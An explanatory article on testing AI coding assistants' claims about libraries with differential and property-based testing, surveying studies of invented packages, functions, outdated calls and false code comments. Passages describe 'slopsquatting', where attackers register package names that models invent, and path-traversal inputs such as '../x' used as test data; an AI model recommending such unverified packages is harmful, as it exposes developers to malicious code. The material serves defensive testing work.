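# Checking AI coding assistants' claims about library behaviour against reference implementations

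## How to tell whether an answer about a library is right

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models to write code and answer questions about it. Much of the code they write relies on libraries, which are collections of reusable code written by other people that a program calls through named functions. A developer who has never used a library can ask the assistant what a function in it returns, which inputs it accepts and when it reports an error.

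Suppose a developer new to Python wants to sort staff records by department. She asks an AI assistant whether `sorted`, Python's function for putting a list in order, keeps people from the same department in their original order. The assistant correctly answers that it does, in fluent prose and with a short example. But a false answer could have read much the same, so she can't tell from the wording whether this one is right, and the example shows the behaviour for only one list.

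Her question is about a behavioural claim, a statement about what a function does on some range of inputs. The assistant made the claim in prose, and she can check it by turning it into a rule and testing whether `sorted` follows that rule on many lists.

Code can depend on a library behaviour that nobody has stated. Suppose the assistant writes a program that sorts the staff by name and then sorts the result by department. The names stay alphabetical within each department only if `sorted` keeps tied records in their earlier order. To check this, the developer must either notice that the program depends on it or test the program's final output.

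An assistant may also write its own version of a library function, for instance because the developer needs it in another language. It then implicitly claims that its version gives the same result as the original on every valid input. The natural check is to run both on the same inputs and compare the results.

### The oracle problem

Deciding whether code's output is right can be much harder than running the code. Software engineers call any means of making that decision a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. It defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. It may be a partial function, which means it gives no verdict on some records.

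The survey compares every real oracle with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle lets errors through. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms by reporting failures that are not defects. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

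An oracle is a way to judge whether a program's output is correct. Some testers use a formal specification, which describes mathematically what the program must do. Others derive an oracle from documentation, an older version or a second program. A crash is nearly always a fault, so judging it takes no special knowledge. When none of these is available, a person checks the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues counted, 317 dealt with formal specifications and 245 with derived oracles. But most testers in industry have no formal specification, and those that exist soon fall out of date. Derived oracles are therefore more useful for checking a library than their share of the literature suggests.

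The developer with the question about `sorted` is better placed than most testers, because she can run the library to see what it does on any one input. The library is her reference, meaning the source of the answer that a test treats as right. A running program used this way is called a reference implementation. Her difficulty is that the claim covers every list, and she can run `sorted` on only some of them.

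Other testers have no such program to consult, sometimes because their software exists to compute an answer that nobody knows beforehand. For this case, Davis and Weyuker proposed a "pseudo-oracle", a second version of the program written either independently by a different team or in a different language. The tester accepts an output when the two versions agree.

### Differential testing

Differential testing applies the same idea on a large scale. The tester gives the same inputs to two or more implementations and examines every difference in output. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* after using it for several years at the computer maker Digital, mainly on C compilers. His colleague Andy Payne had begun the work, drawing on his experience testing the company's Alpha hardware.

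Each cycle started with a generator, the part of a test that produces inputs and therefore determines which cases the test can find. This one produced random C programs, which McKeeman graded on seven levels. A string of random characters seldom got past a compiler's first stage, although one crashed a compiler because a line was too long. At the fifth level, most of the programs compiled and ran. At the seventh, they also printed their variables before exiting, so a wrong value was visible.

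The system then passed each program to several compilers on their own machines and compared the results. It kept a program only if the compiler under test crashed or looped forever, or if the outputs differed. These programs were hard to read, often 500 to 600 lines of dense arithmetic, so the system automatically reduced each one to a simpler program that still failed, a process called shrinking. It tried 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and undid any change that made the failure disappear. Shrinking could take 10,000 compilations or more and typically left a few lines. A person then judged whether those lines exposed a problem worth fixing.

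Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, which served as the reference, though the team also found and corrected a significant number in Digital's own code. A reference implementation has bugs of its own, so a tester who always blamed the new code would often have been wrong.

McKeeman also proposed applying the method to libraries, by generating sequences of calls to Java's run-time library on different platforms and comparing the results. He considered this much simpler than testing compilers, and an intern at Digital wrote such a tester. The method can also compare an old and a new version of one program. Gulzar, Zhu and Han studied this form at Google in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*.

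The input generator is often the weak point, because random inputs tend to exercise the same common paths through a program. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses coverage-guided fuzzing to compare several programs that a language model has written for one request. The fuzzing tool records which parts of the code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new parts.

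### Property-based testing

A tester without a second implementation can still state a rule that every correct output must obey. In property-based testing, a person writes such a rule, called a property, and a tool searches for a counterexample, which is a valid input that breaks it. Claessen and Hughes (2000) built QuickCheck, the tool for the programming language Haskell that made the method popular. A QuickCheck property is an ordinary function that returns true or false. The tool calls it on 100 random inputs by default and reports either that all passed or which input failed.

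The first QuickCheck example tests a claim about a function that reverses a list: that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the original order. QuickCheck refuted this on its first test, with the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. Joining and then reversing them gives [1, -2, 2], but the claim predicts [2, 1, -2]. The library function was correct, and the claim was wrong because the reversed lists have to change places. A developer checking an assistant's answer wants to find this kind of error.

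A claim about a library also needs to specify the range of inputs it covers. Claessen and Hughes point out that addition is associative, meaning (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), for Haskell's integers but not for its floating-point numbers, because each step may round the result. The claim that addition is associative is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the type of number.

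QuickCheck's early counterexamples could be very large, so Andy Gill, a user, extended the tool to look for a smaller failing input after finding the first. This step, called shrinking, is now common in such tools. Posts on the blog of Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, describe cases where shrinking began with one bug and ended with another, or made a bug seem less interesting than it was. A shrunken counterexample is therefore good evidence that a claim fails, but it doesn't reliably show how badly.

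Hypothesis brought the method to a wider public. In *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*, MacIver (2015) presented it as a descendant of QuickCheck that would feel natural to Python programmers. Hatfield-Dodds (2019) explained in a conference talk that the user describes the valid inputs and writes a test that should pass on all of them. The engine then generates the cases, runs them and, if one fails, usually reports a minimal failing example. In April 2026 the project released 28,928 such tests from 1,529 code repositories.

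Finding a good property takes more thought than testing it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) give a list of useful patterns to an AI agent that writes Hypothesis tests by itself. Four of these patterns come up often, and each misses certain kinds of error.

| Kind of property | Example | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip: undoing an operation restores the input | Decoding an encoded text gives the text back | An encoder and a decoder that both return their input unchanged |
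| Invariant: some feature holds whatever the input | Sorting a list neither adds nor removes distinct values | A sort that returns the list exactly as it came |
| Agreement with a slower or simpler version | A fast sort and a plain one give the same list | A fast sort with the same mistake as the plain one |
| Known relation between outputs | eᵃ times e⁻ᵃ equals 1 | A function that computes 2ᵃ instead of eᵃ |

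Testers call the last kind a metamorphic relation. The tester doesn't need to know the correct value of eᵃ for any particular a, but the test has to allow a small tolerance because rounding can move the product slightly away from 1. Checking several properties together rules out more wrong programs than checking any one of them alone. For example, a sort that returns its input unchanged satisfies the invariant in the table, but it fails if the tester also requires each item to be no smaller than the one before.

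A property can require that two versions of a function agree, which is a form of differential testing. The example on the Hypothesis home page tests that a function called `my_sort` gives the same result as Python's `sorted` for any list of integers. Claessen and Hughes suggested using an older version as the oracle, or a slower one simple enough to be "obviously correct". They compared two of their own programs for finding contradictions in logical formulas this way and found three bugs, all caused by unjustified assumptions about the input, such as that no clause would contain the same term twice.

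### What a difference means

When two implementations of one specification disagree on an input, at least one of them must contain a bug, according to He and colleagues. That holds only if the specification determines the output, and McKeeman found many cases where it did not. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer, so two compilers could differ and both be correct. To handle this, his team reran each program that had produced different results, with checks around its arithmetic, and discarded it if it broke the rules of the language. They also printed only a few digits of decimal numbers, since they did not care about differences in rounding.

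A library's documentation may similarly leave some details open, such as the order of items in a result or the wording of an error message. If two versions differ in such a detail, the behaviour was never guaranteed, and code that depends on it is fragile even if it works today. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than a difference, because both may contain the same error.

A test can fail because the generator, the property or the program is wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that errors in their own use of QuickCheck were divided about evenly among the three. A faulty generator can cause a false alarm, for example by feeding an unordered list to a function that accepts only ordered ones. A faulty property reveals a misunderstanding of what the code does. Finding that misunderstanding is a by-product of debugging, but it may be all that someone checking an assistant's claim about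 a library needs.

A function's actual behaviour is what the installed version does when someone runs it. Its documented behaviour is what the manual and code comments describe, and its intended behaviour is what the library's maintainers want it to do. A claim can match one of these but not another.

The agent of Maaz and colleagues tested `easter()`, a function in the Python library python-dateutil that computes the date of Easter, against the reasonable rule that Easter falls on a Sunday. It found various years in which the function's date for the Julian calendar was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the function worked as intended, because of differences between calendar systems, and acknowledged that this was confusing. In the `requests` library, the agent tested whether the class `LookupDict` acts like Python's built-in dictionary, on which it builds. It does not, and a maintainer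 had explained in 2022 that it was not meant to. An assistant that described `LookupDict` as a working dictionary would be wrong about both its actual and its intended behaviour, even though the name makes that description seem natural.

Running the library shows how one version behaves on the inputs tried. That may be enough for a developer who needs a program to work now. A developer who expects to upgrade has more reason to check the documentation, since maintainers may feel free to change behaviour they never documented. But documentation is often partial and ambiguous, according to Barr and colleagues, although developers are more likely to write it than a formal specification.

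### What a pass is worth

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs, but no number of passing tests proves one, unless the tests cover every possible input. Passing tests can still limit how often the claim fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator draws. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

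(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications in a run of operations. For QuickCheck's 100 tests the bound is about 3%, and for 1,000 tests it is 0.3%. Random tests can easily miss failures rarer than the bound. For example, a claim that fails on one input in a million will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time.

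The bound also applies only to inputs that follow the generator's distribution. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into an ordered list. They generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones, which left mostly very short lists. In one run of 100 passing tests, 49 lists were empty, 32 had one item and only 19 were longer. Only those 19 tests apply to longer lists, so the bound for them rises from 3% to about 15%. In another of their programs, more than 95% of the tests that counted were trivial. They reduced that share to between 20% and 25% by writing a custom generator.

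Some commercial tools try to match the inputs that a system meets in real use, so that the failure rate in testing can help estimate the failure rate in service. Someone writing a library function cannot do this, because nobody knows how all its future users will call it. A developer checking a claim for one program is in a better position, because she may know quite well what inputs it receives. Coverage-guided tools choose new inputs based on earlier ones, so the draws are not independent and the 3/n bound does not apply, even where such tools find more errors.

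Random tests can miss behaviour that their generator's inputs never exercise. For example, if `my_sort` agrees with `sorted` on 1,000 random lists of integers, the bound on the disagreement rate for such lists is 0.3%. But two equal integers look the same in either order, so these tests can't show whether `my_sort`, when sorting staff records by department, keeps records from the same department in their original order. To test that, the developer needs a generator that produces records with the same department and different names.

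## What coding assistants get wrong about libraries

Many of the errors assistants make about libraries can be found without a generator or a property. For example, if an assistant recommends a package that does not exist, looking up the name is enough to catch the error. A behavioural test, which compares what a function does with what someone claimed it does, is needed only when the code runs but may still do the wrong thing.

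| Error | Example | Cheapest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The package does not exist | `import securehashlib` | Look up the name in the package index |
| The function or parameter does not exist | `from openai import OpenAIGym` | Import it, or run a type checker |
| The call belongs to another version | `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI` | Run it against the installed version |
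| The call runs but does something else | `np.abs(v)` for the length of a vector `v` | Compare the result with the claim |

Python stops with an error when it can't find something that a program imports. But it gives no error when a program uses `np.abs`, from the numerical library NumPy, to get a vector's length, because the function exists and the argument is valid. For the vector (3, −4), `np.abs` returns (3, 4), the absolute value of each number, instead of the length, 5. The developer will notice only if she compares the result with what she wanted.

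### Packages that do not exist

Most developers install libraries as packages, which they download by name from a public index such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who asks for Python code to make a password safe to store and receives a program that imports `securehashlib`, a plausible name for a package that did not exist.

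Researchers gave 11 models coding tasks in Python, JavaScript and Rust and counted the share of requests that led to at least one invented package. In Python, this ranged from 2.4% for Dracarys, a 70-billion-parameter model from Abacus.AI, to 46.2% for IBM's much smaller Granite 3.0. GPT-4o's rate was 3.5% in Python and 11.0% in Rust. These models date from 2024, and the leading models no longer invent packages at the higher rates.

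Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) with prompts from Spracklen and colleagues, who had measured 16 models released by mid-2024. Across 199,840 answers, the share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). Spracklen and colleagues had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. Their best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%. The best commercial rate has therefore hardly changed since 2024, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has caught up with the commercial models at 4.8%.

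The rates are lower when counted by answer, with between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers containing an invented package. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, largely because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The newest of the five models appeared in March 2026, so these rates may already be somewhat out of date for the leading assistants. They are probably too low for the small models that developers run on their own machines, which tend to invent packages more often, according to *Names Can Hurt* (2026).

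The index shows whether a name exists, but a careless lookup can flag a real library as invented. For instance, Python programs import the OpenCV image library as `cv2`, but its name on PyPI is `opencv-python`. Churilov at first counted some correct imports of this kind as invented. Rechecking every name against the live indexes, with a rule for such imports, lowered each model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

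Installing a package that a coding assistant invented fails unless someone has registered the name, which anyone with an email address can do on PyPI or npm. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the invented package names and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

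Once the attacker has registered the name, looking it up gives false reassurance. Spracklen and co-authors call this "oracle poisoning" in a later paper, because the attacker has corrupted the reference itself. The attack seems rare so far. Churilov found that someone registered a package under about 1% of invented names within six months, and that the accidental publication of a list of such names had no detectable effect. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the indexes have since removed, and someone registered another with malware after the experiment. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several assistants. A developer who finds that a name exists still has to check who published the package and when.

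### Functions and parameters that do not exist

An assistant may use something that a real package doesn't contain. For example, OpenAI's Python library has no `OpenAIGym`, so importing it fails at once. An invented parameter can go unnoticed for longer. `sorted` has a `reverse` parameter but no `descending` parameter, yet Python reports the error in `sorted(staff, descending=True)` only when the program reaches that line. A type checker can find this error earlier because it compares each call with the functions and parameters that the library declares, without running the code.

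*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) evaluates two Python type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on code from six language models. The checkers detected up to 70% of the errors, but a manual analysis identified some categories of error that no such tool could catch. The tool in *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) uses the documentation as its reference. It raised fewer false alarms than language models acting as judges, though it still misses some errors.

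Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, measured how often models invent functions. An API is the set of functions and other features that a library offers to programs. The researchers took 3,000 Python and 3,000 Java library calls from public code, hid either the function name or the arguments, and had StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot fill the gap. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder supplied the original function name in 85% of cases, StarCoder in 76% and Copilot in 64%.

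A different name can still be correct, so two of the researchers sorted a sample of these answers by hand. Copilot named a function that did not exist in 33% of its sampled answers, named a real function that did not suit the task in 25%, and gave an acceptable answer in 27%. If the sample was representative, Copilot invented a function in about 12% of all Python cases. The same calculation gives about 10% for StarCoder and 4% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

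These rates are probably too high for current assistants. The experiments began in early 2024, and two of the models are small. The models also could not run their code and correct it, as many assistants now do.

A call to an invented function usually crashes the program, so the mistake is hard to overlook. But some Python functions accept any parameter name and ignore unknown ones. If an assistant invents a security option for such a function, the program runs without the protection the developer thinks she has switched on.

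### Calls that belong to another version

Code that worked with an older version of a library may fail with the current one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF file with LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Three of the program's import statements did not match LangChain's current version. One imported `PyPDFLoader`, which reads PDF files, from `langchain.document_loaders`, but LangChain had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. Whether such a line works depends on the installed version, so the developer has to run it against that version.

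*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 328 Python problems, each specifying the library version the code must work with. The problems cover 26 libraries and releases from 2014 to 2023. Most of those releases would have been in the models' training data, so the problems mainly test whether a model can distinguish between versions. One problem required a violin plot using version 0.13.0 of the charting library seaborn. GPT-4o-mini used the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

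Each solution had to pass held-out tests, which the model never saw. On the first attempt, OpenAI's o1 scored highest at 51.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.0%. Running the code helped more than reading about the library. With relevant documentation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 48.8% to 56.1%. When it was instead shown the error from one visible test and allowed to try again, it reached 65.9%. Some second attempts passed only the visible test. After its second attempt, GPT-4.1 passed 76.8% of the visible tests but only 63.4% of the held-out ones.

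These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Better models will still make some of these errors, because libraries keep changing after a model's training ends. The models did worst on calls to newly added features, getting 25% to 50% right on the first attempt.

Some new versions keep a function's name and parameters but change what it does. The old call runs without an error but returns a different result, so detecting the change takes a behavioural test. These changes were the rarest in the benchmark, and the models handled them best, getting 55% to 65% right on the first attempt.

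Outdated calls pose a security risk partly because a developer can often make them work by installing an old version of the library, which may lack later security fixes.

### Import errors in fast-changing libraries

In an October 2026 study, Majdoub and colleagues also counted library errors across many programs. They chose 100 public projects that use LangChain or similar frameworks, such as AutoGen and CrewAI. They used ChatGPT to write a coding request based on what each project did, corrected the requests, and had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write the code. Two annotators compared the imports in the resulting 100 files with the official documentation and found 228 errors in 84 of the files, or about 2.7 per affected file.

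The main experiment used 300 new tasks from projects created or still active after June 2025 and added the frameworks LlamaIndex and Agno. Five models wrote code for every task, first from the request alone and then as part of a system meant to prevent library errors. In that system, one AI agent lists the libraries the task needs, and a search tool collects import lines and examples from their documentation. A second agent uses these to write the program. The system then compiles the program and installs any missing packages. A third agent checks the result against the documentation and sends it back for correction if necessary.

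| Model | Library errors, request alone | Library errors, with the system | Files that compiled, request alone | Files that compiled, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 104 | 81% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 114 | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 122 | 67% | 82% |
| Mistral | 302 | 137 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 176 | 61% | 77% |

The errors fell into five categories. In the next table, the last two columns add up the errors of all five models.

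| Category | Example | Share of the 228 errors in the first 100 files | Main experiment, request alone | Main experiment, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | Importing `ChatOpenAI` from its old place in LangChain | 40.8% | 322 | 182 |
| Missing import | Using AutoGen without importing it | 34.6% | 187 | 132 |
| Invented import | `OpenAIGym` | 12.3% | 164 | 76 |
| Deprecated import | Using OpenAI's library in its older style | 7.5% | 373 | 192 |
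| Unused import | Importing `requests` and never using it | 4.8% | 171 | 71 |

Wrong paths and deprecated imports are mostly version errors, and together they made up more than half of the errors in the main experiment. The documentation was the most useful part of the system. Removing the search tool raised DeepSeek-V3's errors from 114 to 177, not far below the 196 it made without any help. Removing the compilation step raised them only to 132.

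The researchers drew the tasks from libraries chosen partly because they change often, so the 84% does not apply to stable ones such as Python's standard library. Several of the models are also old. GPT-5's figures are probably the closest to what a current assistant would produce, and the GPT-5.2 example suggests that the problem persisted after GPT-5.

The compilation figures also overstate how many programs worked. Majdoub and colleagues counted a file as correct if it compiled, and compiling a Python file checks little more than its syntax. They did not test what the programs did, so a file could count as correct even if it misused every function it called.

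Before automatically installing a missing package, the system checks that its name exists on PyPI, but a malicious package registered under an invented name would pass that check.

### Calls that run but do something else

In the `np.abs` example, from Zhuo and colleagues, a model had to complete a function that finds the point farthest from a given one. This requires the lengths of vectors, but the model chose `np.abs`. The researchers call this intent misuse, meaning that the function is real but does not do what the task needs. Intent misuse was only slightly less common than invented functions. Calculated the same way, it occurred in about 3% of all the Python cases for Qwen2.5-Coder, 7% for StarCoder and 9% for Copilot.

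These rates are as old as the ones for invented functions, but this kind of error may well have declined less. An assistant that runs its code before handing it over will see an error if a package or function is missing, but usually not if the code runs and returns a wrong result.

A false description of a real function can do similar damage. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote a comment for a Java method that computes a form of the gamma function. According to the comment, the method throws an exception, Java's way of reporting an error, if a certain parameter is not positive. It actually returns NaN ("not a number"). In Java, the test "NaN > limit" is always false, so a safeguard that rejects values above a limit would let NaN through. A developer who trusted the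 comment would have no reason to check for it.

### Turning comments into tests

Kang and colleagues studied how common such false descriptions are and whether tests could find them. They took 180 public methods from Java projects and had StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 write a comment for each. They checked the 540 comments by hand and found false statements in at least half of StarCoder's, about a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. These models are several generations old, so their rates are probably higher than those of current models.

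Nine existing methods of judging code comments failed to separate GPT-3's accurate comments from its inaccurate ones. One was to ask GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code. Another was CID, a tool that looks for wrong ChatGPT answers by asking related questions. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that CID had done fairly well on questions about which library to choose, with an F1 score of about 0.75. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

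The researchers instead turned each comment into tests and ran them. GPT-3 received the comment, the method's name and parameters, and some help with constructing the objects it needed. It did not see the method's code, which might have led it to test what the code does instead of what the comment claims. It first rewrote the comment as statements of the form "when this condition holds, the method does that". It then wrote three tests for each statement, and the researchers ran them against the method, ignoring any that did not compile.

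The method's code was thus the reference, but a single failed test did not settle the matter, because GPT-3 also made mistakes in the tests. The researchers therefore assumed only that a test passes with probability p₁ if the comment is accurate and with a lower probability p₂ if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each pass then multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, which is more than 1. Each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is less than 1. Taking logarithms and rescaling turns this into a simple score:

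score = passes − w × failures

Here w is the number of passes needed to offset one failure. The score worked best when w was above 10. One false statement makes a comment inaccurate even if the rest is true, so an inaccurate comment may pass most of its tests, and only the few failures indicate the error.

They tried this on the 141 GPT-3 comments they could label confidently, leaving out errors that did not concern behaviour. When one accurate and one inaccurate comment were picked at random, the accurate one scored higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discarding all comments below a certain score would have removed 46% of the inaccurate ones, but also 28% of the accurate ones.

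When the checks worked, they identified the specific error. For example, GPT-3 had written that a Java method for looking up a value in a table returns null (meaning "no value") if it does not recognise the column. A generated test looked up a column called "UnknownCol" and expected null, but the method threw an exception.

Other failures were false alarms. Some tests failed because they needed a file that did not exist. In another case, the comment was correct that a method was out of date and might be removed in a future version. GPT-3 turned this into a claim that the method no longer had any effect, and the test failed because the method still worked.

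This early result comes from one older model and a small set of Java methods. It shows that running tests can reveal false descriptions that the other techniques missed, but a developer would still have to read each failing test to see whether the comment or the test was wrong. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built a year later tested Python libraries in a related way, with property-based testing instead of three fixed tests for each claim.

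## Two claims about Python and JavaScript functions, tested step by step

Property-based testing and differential testing can each be done in a few lines of code. The two claims tested here are illustrations, not recorded answers from a model. Both are false, but each holds for most of the inputs a person would think to try. Programmers have held similar beliefs.

### A file path that leaves its folder

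Suppose a developer is writing a Python web service that lets users download files from the folder `/srv/files`. The program has to turn the file name a user supplies into a full path. An assistant suggests `os.path.join(base, name)` and says the result always stays inside `base`. If the claim is wrong, a user may be able to download any file on the server that the program can read.

For the name `report.txt`, the function returns `/srv/files/report.txt`, as expected. To test the claim on other names, the developer needs a property. The simplest one is that the result starts with the base:

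```python
import posixpath
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

BASE = "/srv/files"

@given(st.text(min_size=1))
def test_stays_inside(name):
    path = posixpath.join(BASE, name)
    assert path.startswith(BASE)
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis generate non-empty strings and run the test on each. `posixpath` is the version of `os.path` for Linux, macOS and other POSIX systems. Importing it directly gives the test the same path rules on every machine.

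The property fails for the name `/`, because the function drops the base and returns `/`, the system's top folder. It also returns the name `/etc/passwd` unchanged, which is the path of a file that lists the server's user accounts.

According to the documentation of Python's *os.path*, `join` ignores everything before a piece that is an absolute path, which on POSIX means one that begins with a slash. This behaviour is therefore not a bug, and the assistant's claim is false. The misunderstanding is natural. In the mailing-list thread *Found a bug in the os.path.join function*, a user expected `a`, `/b` and `c` to give `a/b/c` but got `/b/c`. The user thought the function existed so that nobody had to worry about stray slashes. Someone replied with a link to the documentation.

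### A property that is too weak

The developer now makes her program refuse names that begin with a slash, and changes the generator to match. Every test passes, but the program still isn't safe. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so the name `../x` produces `/srv/files/../x`, which refers to `/srv/x`, outside the base folder. The property still holds because it requires only that the text of the path start with the base.

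She can strengthen it with `normpath`, which removes such detours and turns `/srv/files/../x` into `/srv/x`:

```python
    path = posixpath.normpath(posixpath.join(BASE, name))
    assert path.startswith(BASE)
```

Now `../x` fails, and so does the shorter name `..`, which gives `/srv`. But the property still accepts `../files2/x`. That leads to `/srv/files2/x`, which is in a different folder whose name happens to begin with the same letters. Python's documentation has a warning about this kind of mistake. It describes `commonprefix`, which compares paths one character at a time, as not secure for finding a shared folder, and recommends `commonpath`, which compares whole folder names. The last line of the test should therefore be:

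```python
    assert posixpath.commonpath([BASE, path]) == BASE
```

The table shows how the three versions of the property judge the same names.

| Name | Normalised path | Starts with base | Starts with base after `normpath` | `commonpath` equals base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | `/srv/files/report.txt` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `/` | `/` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `..` | `/srv` | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
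| `../x` | `/srv/x` | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
| `../files2/x` | `/srv/files2/x` | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| `link/x`, where `link` points to `/etc` | `/srv/files/link/x` | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

The last row involves a symbolic link, an entry in one folder that points to another place. `normpath` only edits text, so it doesn't check whether `link` leads elsewhere. According to the documentation, it may change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. `realpath` follows them, but its result depends on which files exist on the machine. To test that case, the developer has to create a folder with a link in it and run the test there. The test is worth running if anyone can put links into `/srv/files`.

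When a property is too weak, its tests still pass, so the developer gets no warning. She can guard against this by trying the property on a few results she already knows are wrong. Trying the first version on the name `../x` alone would have shown that it was too weak.

### How the generator affects what a test finds

Two idealised generators for the path test each choose every character of a non-empty name independently. One chooses with equal probability from the four characters `a`, `b`, `.` and `/`. The other chooses with equal probability from all 1,112,064 characters that Unicode, the international standard for text, can encode.

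With the four-character alphabet, a name begins with a slash one time in four. The chance that none of 100 names does is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. With all of Unicode, the chance that at least one of 100 names begins with a slash is about 100/1,112,064, or 0.009%. The developer would need about 3.3 million names for a 95% chance of finding one. Her 100 passes would still support the usual 3/n bound on the failure rate, but only for names that users are unlikely to type.

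Hypothesis draws differently from both. It doesn't choose characters evenly, and it deliberately includes edge cases, so neither figure predicts how soon it would find the slash. A developer who wants to be sure can describe the names herself:

```python
@given(st.text(alphabet="ab./", min_size=1))
```

The small alphabet makes some failures easy to find and others impossible to find. Of the idealised names with at least three characters, one in 64 begins with `../`. About 21% of runs of 100 such names contain no name that begins this way, but a run of 1,000 almost always contains at least one.

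But suppose the developer makes her program refuse any name whose normalised path doesn't start with the base, and then tests it with the `commonpath` property. The only names that pass this check and still escape the base lead to a folder such as `/srv/files2`. The test will never draw one, because its alphabet lacks letters needed to spell `files`. Changing the base to `/a` for the test solves this, since the name `../ab` then leads to `/ab`, which starts with `/a` but lies outside it.

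### Rounding halves in two languages

In the next claim, a developer is moving a calculation from JavaScript on a web page to Python on a server. The assistant replaces `Math.round(x)` with `round(x)` and says that the two give the same result. The developer can check this by running both functions side by side.

Both functions return the nearest whole number, so they can disagree only when two whole numbers are equally near. According to the page for Python's *Built-in functions*, `round` returns the even one in that case, so `round(0.5)` is 0 and `round(1.5)` is 2. The standard that defines JavaScript, Ecma International's *ECMA-262* (2026), requires the larger one. Both languages return 4 for 3.5, so an example with that number would seem to confirm the claim. But for −3.5, JavaScript returns −3 and Python returns −4.

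The developer doesn't have to know any of this to find the error. She can call JavaScript through Node, a program that runs it outside a browser, and compare the answers:

```python
import subprocess
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

def js_round(x):
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["node", "-p", f"Math.round({x!r})"],
        capture_output=True, text=True, check=True)
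    return float(result.stdout)

@settings(deadline=None)
@given(st.integers(-1000, 1000))
def test_same_rounding(k):
    x = k / 2
    assert round(x) == js_round(x)
```

The `settings` line turns off Hypothesis's time limit, because starting Node for every value is slow. The comparison needs no numerical tolerance, since both functions return whole numbers. The simplest failing input is k = 1, for which x is 0.5. Python returns 0 and JavaScript returns 1.

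This generator is effective because it divides a whole number k by 2. The functions disagree on 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on, and below zero on −1.5, −3.5 and so on. These make up one in four of the values k/2, so the chance that 20 independent draws would all miss the disagreement is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Random real numbers would almost never reveal the difference. Python's `random.random()` returns one of 2⁵³ evenly spaced numbers from 0 up to 1, and only 0.5 is a tie, so the chance of drawing a tie is about one in 9 quadrillion.

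Many programs round something in between, such as prices with two decimal places. One price in 100 ends in .50, and the functions disagree on half of those, which is one price in 200. A test with 100 random prices would miss the difference about 61% of the time, and the developer would need about 600 prices for a 95% chance of finding it. Once the program is in use, it could easily handle that many in a day.

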